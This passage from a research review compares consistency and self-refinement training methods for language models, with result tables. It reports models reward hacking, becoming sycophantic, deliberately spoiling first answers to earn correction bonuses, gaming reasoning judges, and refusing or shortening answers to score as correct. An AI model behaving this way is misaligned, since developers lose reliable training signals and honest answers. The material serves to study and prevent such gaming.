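- **Reward hacking.** The model learned to cheat on tasks, for example by writing code that works only for the known test cases.
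- **Emergent misalignment.** Training on risky financial advice made the model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.
- **Spurious correlation.** The model learned to treat any mention of "ambiance" in a restaurant review as a sign of a good rating.

The main experiments used five models with 7 to 20 billion parameters and five random seeds each. The table gives the average change in each fault, in percentage points, so a positive number means that training made the fault worse:

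| Training | Sycophancy | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft and refine | +7.8 | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 |
| Model scores its own answer | +6.0 | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 |
| Keep answers that match across formats | +4.2 | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 |
| Keep the most confident of three answers | +4.2 | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 |
| Rank answers from three sampling methods | −1.7 | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 |
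| Match outputs on neutral and leading prompts | +10.0 | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 |
| Match activations on neutral and leading prompts | +18.8 | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 |
| Plain self-training on single answers | −0.7 | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.2 |

Draft-and-refine lowered reward hacking in 80% of runs and emergent misalignment in 76%, but sycophancy in only 24%. (One part of the paper puts the average reduction in reward hacking at 9.9 points, slightly less than another part does.) Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy persists because it is a stable habit. Sycophantic answers followed much the same template of praise and agreement, while reward hacking took many forms. A model that has just agreed with a user will probably not object to that agreement when it reviews its draft.

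The evidence against refinement itself is weaker than it appears from the table. Draft-and-refine raised sycophancy more than plain self-training, but the difference between matched runs was not statistically significant. The increase also varied between models. Averaged over the first five methods in the table, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. If these are the same runs as in the table, that one base model accounts for nearly all of the average increase.

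Choosing among several answers can't explain most of the changes either. Africa and Mani prove that picking the highest-scoring answer makes a fault more common if faulty answers tend to score higher, and less common if they tend to score lower. In most of their tests, the score had little connection with the fault. Training on the model's own outputs seems to have been enough to change its behaviour, since reward hacking fell under plain self-training.

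The two methods with the largest effects compare the model's responses to a neutral prompt and a leading one. They may have damaged the models' general abilities. With these methods, the models scored 26% and 28% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing would score about 25%. With the other methods, they scored about 52%. The paper's tables of general ability don't fully agree, so the size of the damage is uncertain.

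Instruction tuning before consistency training is the most promising safeguard, since it almost eliminated the rise in sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B. However, it made little difference to the other faults, and the comparison covers only one pair of models. Irpan and colleagues had earlier found that consistency training reduced sycophancy in ordinary models, whose answers to neutral prompts were usually sound.

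Developers also need to retest the model after training, at the size they intend to use. In two 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking rose by an average of 23.0 points instead of falling, although Africa and Mani ran only one seed for each setting. They also used language models to judge many of the results, and they created all the faults deliberately, so naturally occurring faults might respond differently.

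### Copying the first answer, or spoiling it

Suppose a response earns 1 point if its refined answer is right and λ points if that answer matches its initial one. In the earlier example with 100 questions, the initial answer was right on 60, the refined answer was right on 85, and the two agreed on 62. Ordinary reasoning earns an average of 0.85 + 0.62λ per question, while always copying the initial answer earns 0.60 + λ. Copying earns more once λ exceeds 0.25/0.38, or about 0.66.

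Lowering λ, the weight on agreement, reduces the reward for copying the initial answer. With any λ below 1, correcting a wrong initial answer earns more reward than repeating it. Without an answer key, only the λ term remains, so copying always earns the most.

A reward for improvement creates the opposite problem. Suppose each right answer earns 1 point, and correcting a wrong first answer earns a bonus of 10. A response that is right both times earns 2 points, and one that is wrong and then right earns 11. If training rewards both answers with the response's total, the model can earn more by deliberately giving a wrong first answer and then correcting it.

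Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) tested for both kinds of manipulation in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*. In their method, Self-Disagreement, a model answers a question and then argues against its answer in a separate context. It then judges whether the answer proposed in that challenge is right, and answers the question again. GRPO updates the model on its answers and its judgment, but not on the challenge.

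A response earns 1 point for a correct first answer, 1 for a correct final answer and 0.4 for a correct verdict. It loses 0.5 points if it changes a correct first answer to a wrong one or stays wrong after a correct challenge. A correct final answer earns 2 points instead of 1 if the first answer and the challenge were both wrong.

With a right verdict, a response that is right throughout earns 2.4 points. A response whose first answer and challenge are both wrong but whose final answer is right also earns 2.4, so the reward doesn't discourage spoiling the first answer in that case. Abbasloo and Cheng report seeing this exploit in their own training code.

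They therefore checked the accuracy of first answers, which, averaged over nine tests, rose from 53.3% to 55.6% for Qwen3-8B and from 27.0% to 36.9% for Gemma-2 9B. They also trained both models with SCoRe, using an improvement bonus of 10 times the difference between the two scores. SCoRe limits spoiling by penalising drift in the first attempt, and Qwen3-8B's first answers improved to 55.3%. These averages show no signs of spoiling with either method.

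To check for copying, Abbasloo and Cheng measured how often the final answer merely repeated the challenger's. It did so in 69.3% of cases when only the first answer earned a reward, and in 39.3% to 41.9% when a correct verdict also earned one. The share was 70.5% when they removed the verdict. Rewarding correct verdicts therefore seems to reduce copying.

It doesn't follow that a verdict would stop a model from copying its own first answer under an agreement reward. A model can avoid copying the challenger by refusing to change its mind. Abbasloo and Cheng tested this with 327 questions and 17 challengers, most of them other models. Their results imply these rates:

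| Model | Right first answers lost | Wrong first answers corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 28% | 45% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 6% | 28% | 75.8% |
| Gemma-2 9B, before training | 47% | 52% | 52.1% |
| Gemma-2 9B, after training | 7% | 32% | 67.4% |

Training made both models more accurate overall, but they also accepted fewer good corrections. They still accepted correct challenges in slightly more than half of the cases where their first answer was wrong. An agreement bonus would probably make them even more likely to keep their first answers.

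Training a model to judge its own first answer, with no argument against it, was much less effective than Self-Disagreement. Qwen3-8B trained this way kept a right answer against a wrong challenge 49.6% of the time, compared with 53.3% before training and 88.9% with Self-Disagreement. ThinkTwice guards more directly against spoiling right answers, since it compares first solutions and revisions in separate groups.

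### Rewards that read the reasoning

VideoAuto-R1, PaceReasoner and ThinkTwice reward answers and formatting. This still changes the reasoning trace, but a trace gets no extra reward for sounding convincing. CORA and CLARITY have a judge read the trace and reward its content. GRPO-CARE, ACRE and CoVo are in between, because their rewards depend on which answer the model favours when given the trace, but not on a judgement of the trace's wording.

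A model may learn to write whatever the judge accepts, as happened with CLARITY's small judge. A developer could avoid this by scoring only the answer, or by scoring a summary that the model writes after reasoning.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared these choices in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*. They used a variant of GRPO to train two models to make fewer false statements in long answers. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, split each response into claims and checked them against reference documents. A response received 1 point only if the documents supported every claim, with smaller deductions for bad formatting and too little information.

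In one version, the judge checked every claim in the full trace. In another, it checked only the final answer. In the third, the model summarised its reasoning and the judge checked the summary.

Scoring the full trace was expensive. It improved results on Facts Grounding, which tests whether answers stick to a supplied document, but worsened them on LongFact, which tests general knowledge. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge counted tentative ideas as false claims, even when the model corrected them later in the trace. If so, such a reward could discourage the self-correction that makes reasoning useful.

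They give exact figures for the other two versions. The table shows the share of responses in which every claim was correct:

| Model | What the judge scored | Facts Grounding | FactScore | LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B | Before training | 35.0% | 1.0% | 32.0% |
| MiMo-7B | Answer only | 82.3% | 21.2% | 43.0% |
| MiMo-7B | Summary of reasoning | 79.4% | 10.0% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 47.1% | 5.0% | 38.0% |
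| Qwen3-4B | Answer only | 82.4% | 44.0% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | Summary of reasoning | 79.4% | 44.2% | 73.0% |

Wang and colleagues chose the summary as a compromise, but scoring only the answer did better in four of the six comparisons. The summary did better on another measure, the share of individual claims that were correct. For Qwen3-4B on FactScore, which also tests factual knowledge, that share was 75.7% with the summary and 52.2% without it.

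Hiding the trace from the judge doesn't prevent every kind of gaming. Qwen3-4B's answers on FactScore shrank from 16.6 claims to 5.2 on average when the judge scored only the answer, and to 8.0 with the summary. The trained model also refused to answer about 30% of the questions, and a refusal with no claims counted as correct. Some of the improvement therefore came from saying less, despite the deduction for giving too little information.

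The study measured accuracy and didn't examine whether scoring the trace taught the models to write misleading reasoning. Wang and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues, who found that directly supervising the trace can bring modest gains but may also encourage models to game the reward. A developer who only wants the initial and refined answers to match can avoid that risk, because comparing them doesn't require a judge to read the trace.
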